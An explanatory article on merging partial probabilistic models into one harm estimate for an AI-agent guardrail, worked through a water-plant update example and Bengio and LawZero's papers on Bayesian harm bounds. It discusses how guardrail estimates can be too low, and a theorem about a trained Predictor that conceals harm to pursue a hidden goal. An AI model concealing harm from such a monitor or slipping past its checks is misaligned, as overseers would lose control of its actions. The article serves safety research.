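# Combining partial world models into one probability of harm

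## What combining partial models of harm means

Combining partial models of harm means turning several limited estimates of what an action will do into one probability that the action causes harm. The task arises when overseeing AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own by running code, sending messages or operating equipment. One safety proposal places a check called a guardrail between the agent and the world. The guardrail estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate passes a set limit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, contrasts this with testing an AI system before release. Tests are spot checks, so a system that passes them may still be dangerous in conditions the testers did not think of.

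A guardrail usually has to draw its knowledge of consequences from several sources. Suppose an AI agent that maintains a water plant proposes to install an update on the plant's control system. Harm (H) occurs if the update is faulty (F) and the operators miss the fault (M). Three models bear on the decision. A software model based on the vendor's code and test results gives P(F) = 0.10. An operations model based on drills and shift logs gives P(M) = 0.20. An incident-records model, which counts the outcomes of earlier updates at similar plants, gives P(H) = 0.20.

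Suppose the plant's owner has set the limit at 0.05. Multiplying the software and operations figures gives 0.02, so the update goes ahead. The incident records alone give 0.20, so the guardrail blocks it. Averaging all three figures gives about 0.17, which also blocks the update, but 0.17 is not the probability of any event, since the three figures concern three different events. The three figures also cannot all be right, because H never happens without F and so cannot be more probable than F.

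### The basic terms

A *theory*, or world model, is a description of how the world works that assigns probabilities to events. The models at the water plant are *partial theories* because each gives probabilities for only some of the relevant variables, or only in some circumstances. The software model leaves out the operators, and there is no code in the operations model. The incident-records model covers H but not the events that lead to it, and it applies to this plant only to the extent that the plant resembles those in the records.

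A *joint distribution* assigns a probability to every combination of the variables' values. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations. The assignment below is one of many that agree with both the software model and the operations model.

| | Operators miss a fault (M) | Operators catch a fault (not M) |
|---|---|---|
| Update faulty (F) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Update sound (not F) | 0.14 | 0.76 |

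Here M means that the control room is in a state where a fault would go unnoticed, so M has a probability even when the update is sound. The top row adds up to 0.10 and the left column to 0.20, as the two models require. H is the top left cell, 0.06.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. P(M | F), the probability that operators miss the fault given that the update is faulty, is 0.06 divided by 0.10, or 0.60. That is three times the general figure of 0.20. The two figures are consistent, and such a gap is plausible because an update that corrupts the pump controls may also corrupt the alarms.

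The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of one to four. Many calculations use the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a move from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as a move from 33 to 50 percent.

A *prior* is the probability of a theory or event before some data come in, and a *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Suppose the software model contains two theories about the vendor: that it tests carefully, in which case 5 percent of updates are faulty, and that it tests carelessly, in which case 30 percent are. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of a fault is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30, which is the 0.10 of the example. If the vendor's next update is faulty, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of a fault under that theory, then rescales the results to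 sum to 1. The posteriors are 0.4 for careful and 0.6 for careless, and the probability of a fault in the following update rises to 0.20. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set the priors by simplicity, so that a theory's prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down.

Probabilities are *coherent* when they could all come from a single joint distribution. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of language models as forecasters, treats coherence as a precondition for reading a model's answers as posteriors, and equates incoherence with exposure to a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who puts the chance of a fault at 0.10 and the chance of no fault at 0.95 will pay 1.05 for two tickets, one on each outcome,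 and get back exactly 1.

Even a guardrail that asks one large AI model for P(H) may have to reconcile conflicting estimates, because a single model's probabilities can be inconsistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven frontier language models for the probability of an event, and then, in separate calls, for the probability of each hidden cause and of the event given each cause. The pieces should add up to the direct answer, as the two theories about the vendor add up to 0.10. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two routes differed by less than two percentage points on average. The gaps were widest when the event was a conjunction of linked claims, as H is at the water plant, and the evidence came in words instead of numbers. In those cases, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was 0.80 in log-odds, which is almost 20 percentage points near the middle of the scale. A coherent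 set of probabilities can still be wrong throughout, but within every model that Potash tested, larger gaps went with larger errors.

The *guardrail threshold* is the harm probability above which the guardrail blocks an action. It applies to one action at a time, so small risks can add up across actions. If each of 25 actions carries an independent harm probability of 0.1, the chance of at least one harm is about 93 percent. Some designs compare the action with doing nothing. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set the threshold on how much acting raises the log-odds of harm compared with abstaining. On that scale, an update that raises the risk of unsafe water from 1 to 2 percent is a far larger increase than one that raises it from 20 to 21 percent.

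### Rivals, complements and shared evidence

Models can stand in three relations to one another, and each calls for a different operation.

Rival models give different probabilities for the same event. If the plant's owner commissioned another software model and it gave P(F) = 0.30, the two software models would be rivals, and the natural way to combine them would be some kind of weighing. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their harm probabilities gives every member an equal vote. The average can mislead when the member who is right is in the minority, so the paper also derives bounds from the most cautious theory that is still plausible. If the members are not equally wise, each vote should be weighted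 by how plausible that member's theory is.

Complements cover different variables, so the software and operations models do not disagree, and averaging them cannot give the probability of H. They have to be joined: P(H) = P(F) × P(M | F). Engineers do this in fault trees, diagrams that trace how component failures lead to the failure of a whole system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case of two redundant components that each fail at most once in n times. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at most once in n² times. At the water plant, assuming independence would give P(H) = 0.02, while the table above gives 0.06, and whether the update goes ahead depends on which figure is used.

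Reports can also rest on shared evidence. Suppose the odds of a fault are one to nine, a probability of 0.10, and a log of earlier faults triples them to one to three, a probability of 0.25. If two models both use this log and the guardrail treats their findings as independent, it triples the odds twice and gets even odds, a probability of 0.50. To correct this, the guardrail must count the log only once. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme form of the problem. If the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat, a model trained directly on that text would come to repeat the claim, and each repetition in the text would make the error worse. The paper's remedy is to record every claim as something a particular source said, so that the model learns from repetition about the people who make the claim and not necessarily about the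 Earth.

Combining estimates with the wrong operation can be worse than not combining them. Multiplying the rival software estimates, 0.10 and 0.30, as though they were probabilities of separate steps required for harm, gives 0.03, which is lower than either estimate and passes the guardrail. Averaging the complementary estimates, 0.10 and 0.20, gives 0.15, which doesn't estimate any relevant probability.

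One model is often related to others in several ways at once. The incident-records model is a rival to the estimate of H from joining the software and operations models. If its records and the shift logs describe some of the same missed alarms, it also shares evidence with the operations model.

### Why the theories stay partial

One complete theory covering software, operators and past incidents would be the obvious solution, but a theory that explains all the evidence will generally be too large for the calculations a guardrail has to make while an agent waits. Work on harm guardrails often starts from complete theories. In the oracle paper, which appeared at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a theory is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe, together with a harm probability for each action and context. Bengio and colleagues list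 "partial specification of theories" among their open problems. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people facing a risky decision cautiously imagine what could go wrong. The guarantees would then no longer depend on giving some prior probability to a single model that gets the entire world right.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains why a system with limited computing power would end up with several approximate theories even if it set out to find one. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI", which generates theories to explain data and uses a neural network to answer questions from them. To calculate a theory's posterior probability, the system needs the probability of the data under that theory. Theories and data each cover only some aspects of the world, so the system would have to sum over all the possibilities for the rest.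 That takes too much computation to do exactly, so the neural network approximates it. A very detailed theory gives high probability to only a few configurations of the data. A rough approximation tends to miss them, so the theory scores lower than it would under an exact calculation. A coarser theory whose predictions can be calculated fairly accurately with little computation scores better, but only in the domain where its simplifications hold.

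The paper uses quantum physics as an example. Its equations apply in principle to molecules and cells, and simulations can use them for small physical systems. Larger molecules require too much computation, so the system would come to rely on chemical theories that are faster to use but somewhat less general and accurate. As the things being modeled get larger still, it would shift from chemistry to biology for the same reason, though biology predicts only rather abstract properties. The system would therefore keep physics, chemistry and biology, and use each within its own range.

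This argument is qualitative, from a paper that omits equations by design, and no experiment supports it, though it does fit the history of science. It also creates a problem for a guardrail. A theory can now have a low posterior either because the evidence counts against it or simply because it takes a lot of compute to run. If the theory that predicts harm is hard to run, the guardrail will discount the warning for a reason unrelated to whether the theory is true.

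The committee picture also assumes that exactly one theory is right, which is why the posteriors add up to one. But physics and chemistry can both be right, and so can the software and operations models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* places theories with overlapping claims inside the same causal model, where they can all be true, but also describes them as competitors that remain under consideration because data and computation are scarce. Both descriptions can be right, since chemistry and physics complement each other when they cover different questions but compete when both give a probability for the same reaction.

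Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can be incomplete as long as it has the right level of detail for the safety requirement and represents where each piece applies and how uncertain it is. Approximate models can then serve as modules of one another. A model of a fluid, for example, can use a model of molecules, which can use a model of atoms. The pieces may also differ in rigour. Engineers can model a sensor far more rigorously than they can model people, and in the water plant they can likewise model the code more rigorously than the control room.

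### The order of work

For the water plant, the first step is to state the three reports in common terms. This means checking whether they concern the same update, plant and period, and whether the operations model's 0.20 applies to all shifts or only to those on which something has gone wrong. The next step is to check whether the reports can all be true. This has to come second because an apparent contradiction may just be a difference in wording.

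Once reports have passed the check or been repaired, the analyst pools the rival ones and joins the complementary ones. The analyst then corrects for shared evidence, which requires knowing what each model learned from, and decides how precisely to state the result. Bengio and colleagues advise a stricter threshold when the estimate of harm is uncertain, and with reports as thin as these, giving a range may be more honest than giving a single number. Finally, the analyst tests the combined estimates against what happened after other updates, at this plant and elsewhere.

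## Complete theories: Bayesian averaging and cautious bounds

Combining theories is a solved problem when every theory is complete and exactly one of them is true. Suppose the owner of the water plant had three complete theories instead of the partial models. Under the routine theory, faulty updates are rare and operators catch nearly all the faults. Under the night-shift theory, the crew on duty when the update is installed misses most alarms. Under the silent-alarm theory, the update corrupts the pump controls and also switches off the alarms. Each theory gives a probability for every test result, drill and incident report the plant has on file, and a probability of harm for every action.

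### Averaging over the theories

Bayes' rule sets the weights, as it did for the two theories about the vendor. For a theory T and data D,

P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / Σ P(T′) × P(D | T′),

where the sum runs over all the theories. P(D | T) is the *likelihood*, the probability that T gives to the data the plant actually collected. The harm probability of an action x is then the average of the theories' own harm probabilities, with the posteriors as weights:

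P(H | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(H | x, T, D).

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging and the result a posterior predictive probability. Once the priors are set, the rule requires no further choices. Suppose the three theories have the following values after updating on the data.

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Night-shift | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
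| Silent-alarm | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The products add up to 0.077, which is above the plant's limit of 0.05, so the guardrail blocks the update. More than half of the total comes from the silent-alarm theory, which has only a 5 percent chance of being true.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues argue for averaging on safety grounds. Ordinary training rewards a neural network for fitting the data, so when several explanations fit equally well, the network can assign all the probability to one of them without penalty. A guardrail that adopted only the routine theory would put the probability of harm at 0.01 and allow the update. A guardrail that averages can reject an action that is dangerous under only some plausible interpretations of the evidence or the safety rules.

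### Bounds from cautious theories

An average can still be far from the truth. If the silent-alarm theory is true, the probability of harm is 0.90, nearly twelve times the average. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024) proposes a stricter rule, which rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm from it. If the true theory is among the plausible ones and none of them predicts harm, the action is safe. The system would apply the rule by searching for a theory whose posterior probability multiplied by its predicted probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In the example, the largest product is 0.045.

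Bengio and colleagues turned this idea into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their Proposition 3.3 also selects the theory with the largest product, but uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. Here it selects the silent-alarm theory, so the estimate is 0.90. According to the proposition, after enough data the selected theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. The selected theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's and its posterior is no larger, so its harm probability must be at least as large.

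The proposition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. This assumption would fail at the plant as soon as its operators retrained after an accident. The theories must also be countable, meaning that they could be numbered, and no two may make identical predictions. One of them must be true and have a prior probability above zero.

The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, and with less data the estimate can be too low. If the silent-alarm theory gave a harm probability of 0.40 instead of 0.90, its product would be 0.020. The rule would then select the night-shift theory, and the estimate would be 0.10, a quarter of the real risk if the silent-alarm theory were true.

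The length of the wait depends on how differently the theories predict the data. On average, each observation raises the log-odds of the true theory against a rival by an amount called the relative entropy. If one theory puts the chance of a faulty update at 5 percent, a rival puts it at 30 percent, and 5 percent is right, about a dozen updates typically raise the odds tenfold. If the theories instead put the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000, and the lower figure is right, a tenfold increase typically takes about 7,500 observations. It can therefore take a very long time to distinguish theories that differ only about rare accidents.

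The remaining theorems do not require independent data. Proposition 4.2 shows that, for any δ between 0 and 1, the posterior of the true theory has a probability of at most δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.20, the posterior has at most a 5 percent chance of ever falling below 0.01, however long the guardrail runs.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. Each observation multiplies this reciprocal by a ratio: the probability that the weighted average of all the theories gave to the observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. Because observations occur with the true theory's probabilities, those probabilities cancel in the ratio's expected value, leaving the sum of the averaged probabilities. That sum is at most one, so the reciprocal does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a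 stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a stock has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, because otherwise buying it and selling at that point would be profitable on average.

Proposition 4.5 uses this result to build a set of plausible theories that probably includes the true one. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. In the example, the night-shift theory has a posterior of 0.25 out of a combined 0.95, or 26 percent, and the silent-alarm theory has 0.05 out of a combined 1.00, or 5 percent. At α = 0.1, the set contains the routine and night-shift theories, and the estimate is 0.10. At α = 0.04, it contains all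 three, and the estimate is 0.90.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true harm probability, at any time or for any action. The data need not be independent and two theories may make the same predictions, but there must still be countably many theories, and the true one must have a positive prior. If the three theories started with equal priors, α = 0.1 would give a guarantee of just under 70 percent, and α = 0.04 just under 88 percent. The set matters because a simpler bound in the same paper is too loose to be useful in this example. That bound divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior, which gives 2.7 at 95 percent confidence, and a probability is never above 1.

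Nobody can check the condition on α directly, because it depends on the true theory's prior and nobody knows which theory is true. If the prior halves with every bit of a theory's description, a true theory 20 bits long starts at about one in a million. A 95 percent guarantee then requires an α below about one in 20 million. With α that small, the set may include many far-fetched theories, and any one of them can block an action. For example, a theory that the first 999 updates are harmless and the thousandth poisons the water fits those 999 updates as well as the routine theory does. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might reduce it.

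Some theories make the same predictions about everything the guardrail observes, so more data won't favor one over another. Suppose one theory defines harm as unsafe water, and another defines it as an entry for unsafe water in the plant's log. While the log is accurate, the ratio of their posteriors stays the same. If someone falsifies the log, the new entries favor the theory about the log. With a small α, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the first falsification. A guardrail using the maximum could therefore block the first attempt, as long as the theory about the water also counts tampering as harm.

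### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms whose payouts it doesn't know. Each of the 10 arms had 10 known features, each marked zero or one. A hidden list of 10 zeros and ones determined which features paid. An arm's average reward was the number of paying features it had, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of one. The agent initially considered all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally likely and updated its beliefs after every reward.

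If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Otherwise an episode lasted up to 25 steps. The limit was roughly the expected reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous.

The experiment tested four guardrails, one at a time, over 10,000 episodes and at several thresholds. One had access to the hidden list, to show what perfect knowledge would achieve. Another used the posterior average, and the other two used Propositions 3.3 and 4.5. Each guardrail blocked an arm when its estimate of the explosion probability exceeded the threshold. If it blocked every arm, the episode ended early.

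With perfect knowledge, explosions almost disappeared at strict thresholds, but they were common at a threshold of 0.1 because the permitted risks add up over 25 steps. The posterior average prevented all explosions at strict thresholds and allowed many at loose ones, generally with less reward than with perfect knowledge. The guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better on both measures and sometimes worse on both. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as conservative as the one from Proposition 4.5 with a low α.

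A separate test, in which the agent chose arms at random, no arm was blocked and nothing exploded, measured how often the estimate from Proposition 4.5 was too high. At larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But each hidden list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. With a large α, the overestimates came from safer arms, while estimates for arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5 were usually too low. A guardrail with errors like these can block harmless actions and let dangerous ones through.

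The cautious bound thus had no consistent advantage over the plain average, except at settings where the agent could do very little. The game was also an easy case, because the true list was always among the candidates and 1,024 theories are few enough for an exact calculation.

### When the true theory is missing

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an example of what can happen when the true theory has no prior weight. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories considered give heads a probability of 70 percent and 30 percent. Each head moves the log-odds one step toward the 70 percent theory, and each tail moves them one step back. The posterior never settles, and repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty in one theory and then in the other. If only one of the theories predicts harm from an action, the guardrail's verdict will keep changing.

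*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the harm bounds, argues that they guarantee nothing if the true theory is missing. It adds that checking that the true theory is included would mean verifying that the system models the world adequately wherever harm could occur, which is the safety problem the bounds were supposed to solve.

The first criticism is slightly too strong because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, with independent data the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the process that produced the data. This helps somewhat with predicting data but little with estimating harm, because a theory can match thousands of routine updates and still be wrong about the dangerous one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a posterior concentrated on one model doesn't show that the model is true, and recommends checking separately whether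 the model fits at all. It also notes that stacking, which sets weights by testing predictions on held-out data, can predict better than posterior weights in this situation.

The charge of circularity is harder to answer, though a guardrail can work without the true theory. The estimate from Proposition 4.5 is high enough whenever the plausible set contains a theory that rates the action at least as harmful as it really is, even if that theory's explanation is wrong. But Proposition 4.2 protects only the true theory, so further evidence may remove a false, pessimistic theory from the set.

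### LawZero's predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a new version of the scheme in 2026. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate a single posterior over causal models. The variables in these models are statements that can be true or false, and each has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and some random noise. The training data attribute most claims to their sources.

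The proposal also assumes that the truth is among its theories. Its version of this assumption, called realizability, is that at least one causal model yields the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues support it by allowing causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which covers every known scientific model. But in a set this broad, long theories start with very small priors, and no computer can search the whole set. Bengio's 2024 post treats missing a theory as the most serious error the system can make. If a neural network gives almost no weight to a plausible theory, it will almost never sample that theory, so it won't discover the mistake.

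The Predictor supplies the harm probabilities for acting and for abstaining, and the guardrail compares the rise in log-odds between them with its trigger. Suppose the harm probability is 0.077 for installing the update and 0.05 for keeping the old software. Installing then raises the log-odds by 0.46, from −2.94 to −2.48. The guardrail would block the update with a trigger of 0.4 and allow it with a trigger of 0.5. If a security hole in the old software raised the harm probability of keeping it to 0.12, installing the update would lower the log-odds, and no positive trigger would block it. The paper assumes that abstaining is the cautious option and leaves cases like this to separate analysis.

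These probabilities are posterior averages, so the new guardrail no longer takes the maximum over plausible theories. Instead, it uses a conservative trigger to allow for errors in the estimates. In the example, the silent-alarm theory would have a weight of 5 percent in the average, however high the probability of harm it predicted.

The paper's safety theorem addresses the further danger that training might produce a Predictor that conceals harm to pursue a hidden goal. It bounds the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group with similar errors on the training objective. The second is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, but neither can be computed directly. They illustrate the first with a chatbot that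 could do severe harm only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000.

That arithmetic gives no protection against harm from a single error, such as one wrongly approved update at the water plant. The theorem explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its standard for safety is the ideal posterior, so a Predictor that repeats the posterior's underestimate of a hazard still counts as safe. A separate assumption is that the actions approved under the ideal posterior don't add up to too much risk over time. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, hostile queries, several Predictors interacting, or agents built on a Predictor.

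The paper's announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also lists misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems as outside the argument. In it, research director Iulian Serban calls the system "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The theorem does not support that description, because a guardrail that checks actions one at a time depends on getting individual estimates right.

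### Why partial theories break the scheme

To reduce the danger of missing theories, Bengio suggested having the AI read the whole scientific literature and consider every theory in it. The AI would then miss a plausible theory only if humans had missed it too. But published theories are partial, as Bengio acknowledges, and Bayes' rule as set out above cannot weigh partial theories against one another.

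Likelihoods are not a fair way to compare partial models that cover different data. The plant's software model gives probabilities for test results but not for drills, and the operations model gives them for drills but not for test results. Suppose there are 40 test results and 200 drills, and each model gives a probability of 0.9 to every outcome it covers. The software model's likelihood is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 0.015. The operations model's is 0.9 to the power of 200, or about 7 in 10 billion. With equal priors, Bayes' rule would favor the software model by about 21 million to one because it covers fewer outcomes, although the two models predict equally well. A theory that covered no data would have a likelihood of one, so Bayes' rule would favor it over both.

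For measured quantities, even the choice of units can change a theory's posterior. A model of water pressure gives a probability density, which is a probability per unit of pressure, so the density per pascal is 100,000 times smaller than the density per bar. This factor cancels out when every theory covers the same readings, but if only one theory covers them, switching from bar to pascal lowers its posterior.

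One possible fix is to complete every partial theory with a shared background model for the variables it leaves out. All the likelihoods then cover the same data, but each theory's score depends on how much better it predicts its own variables than the background model does. A background model that predicts drills badly favors the operations model, and one that predicts test results badly favors the software model. The two completed theories would also still be treated as rivals, when it makes more sense to use both.

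That competition comes from the scheme's other assumption, that exactly one theory is right. The plant's owner might be 90 percent sure that the software model is right and 80 percent sure that the operations model is. These can add up to 170 percent because both models can be right. Rescaling them to 53 and 47 percent would assume that exactly one is right, which nobody believes. Only the four combinations of right and wrong exclude one another. If the two judgments are independent, the probabilities are 0.72 that both models are right, 0.18 that only the software model is, 0.08 that only the operations model is, and 0.02 that neither is. Averaging over these combinations is valid, but 20 theories have more than a million of them, and when neither model is right, there is no model to make a prediction.

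Even with good weights, the average could not be computed, because it needs a harm probability from every theory and neither the software model nor the operations model gives one. The maximum in Proposition 4.5 needs the same probabilities, so it could not be computed either.

LawZero replies, in a footnote to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that one causal model can hold several overlapping theories at once, as mentioned earlier. The competing hypotheses are then whole causal models that all cover the same data, so their posteriors are comparable again. At the water plant, one causal model could contain the software model's account of faults (F), the operations model's account of missed alarms (M), and an equation that makes harm (H) true when F and M both are.

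That causal model must also specify whether a faulty update makes missed alarms more likely, which neither partial model covers. With the figures from the joint distribution in the previous section, the probability of harm is 0.02 without this link and 0.06 with it. If none of the test results or drills shows how operators respond to a faulty update, they fit both causal models equally well, and the models' relative probability depends only on the prior. A prior that favors short descriptions favors the model without the link. If the link takes three extra bits to describe, the model without it is eight times as probable, and the average probability of harm is about 0.024. The update then meets the limit of 0.05 because the prior favors simplicity, even though there is no evidence that the link is absent.

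Records of faults and missed alarms happening together would help, and the incident records may contain some. But the incident-records model is hard to fit into the same causal model, because the paper's definition gives each variable exactly one equation. H already has one, so the direct estimate of 0.20 cannot be added as a second. It could enter as data about other plants, but then the causal model would also have to describe how those plants resemble this one. Bengio and colleagues expect to need a formalism that handles constraints and levels of abstraction better, and they leave that to future work. LawZero's reply therefore works only after someone has joined the partial theories into complete causal models. For the plant's three reports, that means first finding out whether they can all be true at once.

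## Checking whether the claims can all be true

Several claims can all be true if at least one joint distribution agrees with all of them. To test this, an analyst writes each claim as a constraint on the probabilities of named variables and records where the claim holds. The water plant example has four constraints, one for each of the three models and one for the definition of harm.

| Source | Constraint | Where it holds |
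|---|---|---|
| Software model | P(F) = 0.10 | This vendor's updates |
| Operations model | P(M) = 0.20 | This plant, all shifts |
| Incident-records model | P(H) = 0.20 | Similar plants |
| Definition of harm | H happens exactly when F and M both do | This update |

The last column matters as much as the figures, because the figures conflict only if the analyst assumes that the harm rate at similar plants also applies to this one. That assumption therefore belongs on the list, since the analyst could drop it if the check fails.

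### Naming the variables

The check works only if a variable means the same thing in every row. In LawZero's proposal, the variables are true-or-false statements, and each variable's name is a full sentence in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Bengio and colleagues call these *statement-variables*. A sentence about rain in Montreal on a particular date qualifies, even before anyone knows whether it is true. "Red is the best color" doesn't qualify until it specifies who prefers red. "The update is faulty" is also too vague, so the name for F would need to give the version of the update, the plant, the date and what counts as a fault.

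Even a full sentence can mean different things in different models. Suppose that in the operations model, a fault is missed when nobody acknowledges the alarm within five minutes, while incident investigators count it as missed when nobody acts before unsafe water leaves the plant. If both use the sentence "the operators miss the fault", the analyst will treat two events as one, and the check may report a contradiction that doesn't exist or overlook a real one. If the analyst instead gives one event two names, the check will treat them as unrelated events and find no conflict, however much their figures differ.

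Bengio and colleagues expect training to settle what each sentence means. A statement-variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contrary claims from many sources, and an odd reading would usually explain these less well. If the data fit several readings, the Predictor should stay uncertain rather than commit to the wrong one. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers change under paraphrase or translation. But if two events nearly always coincide in the data, the Predictor has little evidence to tell them apart. The two meanings of a missed fault differ when an operator acknowledges the alarm promptly and then does the wrong thing. Such cases may be rare in the data, but a guardrail has to get them right.

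### The check as a linear program

Once the variables are defined, checking whether the claims can all be true means looking for four probabilities, one for each combination of F and M, that satisfy every claim. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to one. Each claim is a linear equation in them. For example, P(F) = 0.10 means that the probabilities of the two combinations with a faulty update add up to 0.10. Conditional claims are linear too, since P(M | F) = 0.60 means that P(F and M) is 0.60 times P(F).

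Linear programming is a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. It can also determine whether any four numbers satisfy all the equations. George Boole posed this problem in 1854, Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 that it is a linear program, and Nils Nilsson introduced it to artificial intelligence in 1986. The same method can check whether a single language model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

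With only the software and operations figures as constraints, the largest possible P(H) is 0.10, if the operators miss every fault, and the smallest is 0, if they catch every one. These limits are an instance of the Boole-Fréchet bounds:

max(0, P(F) + P(M) − 1) ≤ P(F and M) ≤ min(P(F), P(M)).

The earlier figure of 0.02 assumes independence, which is not part of either model. The plant's limit of 0.05 lies inside the range, so these two models are not enough to decide whether to install the update, and a guardrail might do better to report the whole range. Adding P(H) = 0.20 from the incident records leaves no solution, because 0.20 is above the top of that range.

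In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) describe the coherent values of three such probabilities as a solid with four corners inside a cube. The corners represent the cases where both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, and neither does. The solid fills one sixth of the cube, so three figures chosen at random would fail the check five times in six.

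### The bet that cannot win

The contradiction also makes a Dutch book possible, meaning a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined incoherence by this sure loss. Suppose a trader will buy or sell tickets at the three models' figures, where each ticket pays 1 if its event happens. An opponent sells the trader a ticket on harm (H) for 0.20 and buys one on a fault (F) for 0.10, so the trader starts 0.10 down. If harm occurs, there was also a fault, so the trader collects 1, pays out 1 and loses 0.10 overall. If the update is sound, neither ticket pays and the trader again loses 0.10. If the operators catch a fault before it causes harm, the trader pays out 1 and loses 1.10 overall.

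Hess and Levine prove the link between incoherence and Dutch books with Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. Either the constraints have a solution or some weighted sum of them is a contradiction. The weights are the stakes of the bet, so the bet shows which constraints conflict. In the example, the tickets cover only F and H, so the operations model is not involved and the conflict is between the software model and the incident records. The bet doesn't show which of these two is wrong.

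### When every pair of models agrees

Comparing the models two at a time would have caught this contradiction, but it can miss others. Suppose the plant has three pumps and three maintenance models, each covering a different pair of pumps. In every model, each pump has a 50 percent chance of running, and there is an 80 percent chance that exactly one of the two is running. Any two models give the same probability for the pump they share, and both can be true.

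The three claims cannot all be true. At any moment, either all three pumps are in the same state and no pair differs, or one pump differs from the other two and exactly two pairs differ. Since at most two pairs can differ at once, the three probabilities can add up to at most 2, but the models' figures add up to 2.4.

In 1962 the Soviet mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out when agreement on shared variables is enough to guarantee that models fit a single joint distribution. To apply the test, the analyst lists the set of variables each model covers, then crosses out any variable that appears in only one set and any set that lies wholly inside another, repeating until nothing more can be removed. If nothing is left, models that agree wherever they overlap always have a joint distribution. Otherwise, some probabilities can agree on every overlap and still fit no joint distribution.

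For pumps A, B and C, the sets are AB, BC and CA. Every pump appears in two sets and no set lies inside another, so the analyst cannot cross out anything. Without the CA model, A and C each appear in only one set, so the analyst can cross them out. Both remaining sets then contain only B, so the analyst can cross out one of them as redundant and then B itself, which leaves nothing.

The theorem assumes that each model gives a full joint distribution for its own variables and that no logical rule links the variables of different models. The three original models at the water plant have no variables in common, so they pass the crossing-out test. They contradict each other only because of the definition of harm, which the linear program includes as a constraint.

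### Moving to the nearest coherent set

If the check fails, the analyst can re-examine the models or just adjust the figures, usually to the nearest coherent set. If distance is the sum of the squared changes, the nearest set to the plant's figures is P(F) = 0.15, P(M) = 0.20 and P(H) = 0.15. This moves the two conflicting figures, P(F) and P(H), to their midpoint and leaves P(M) unchanged.

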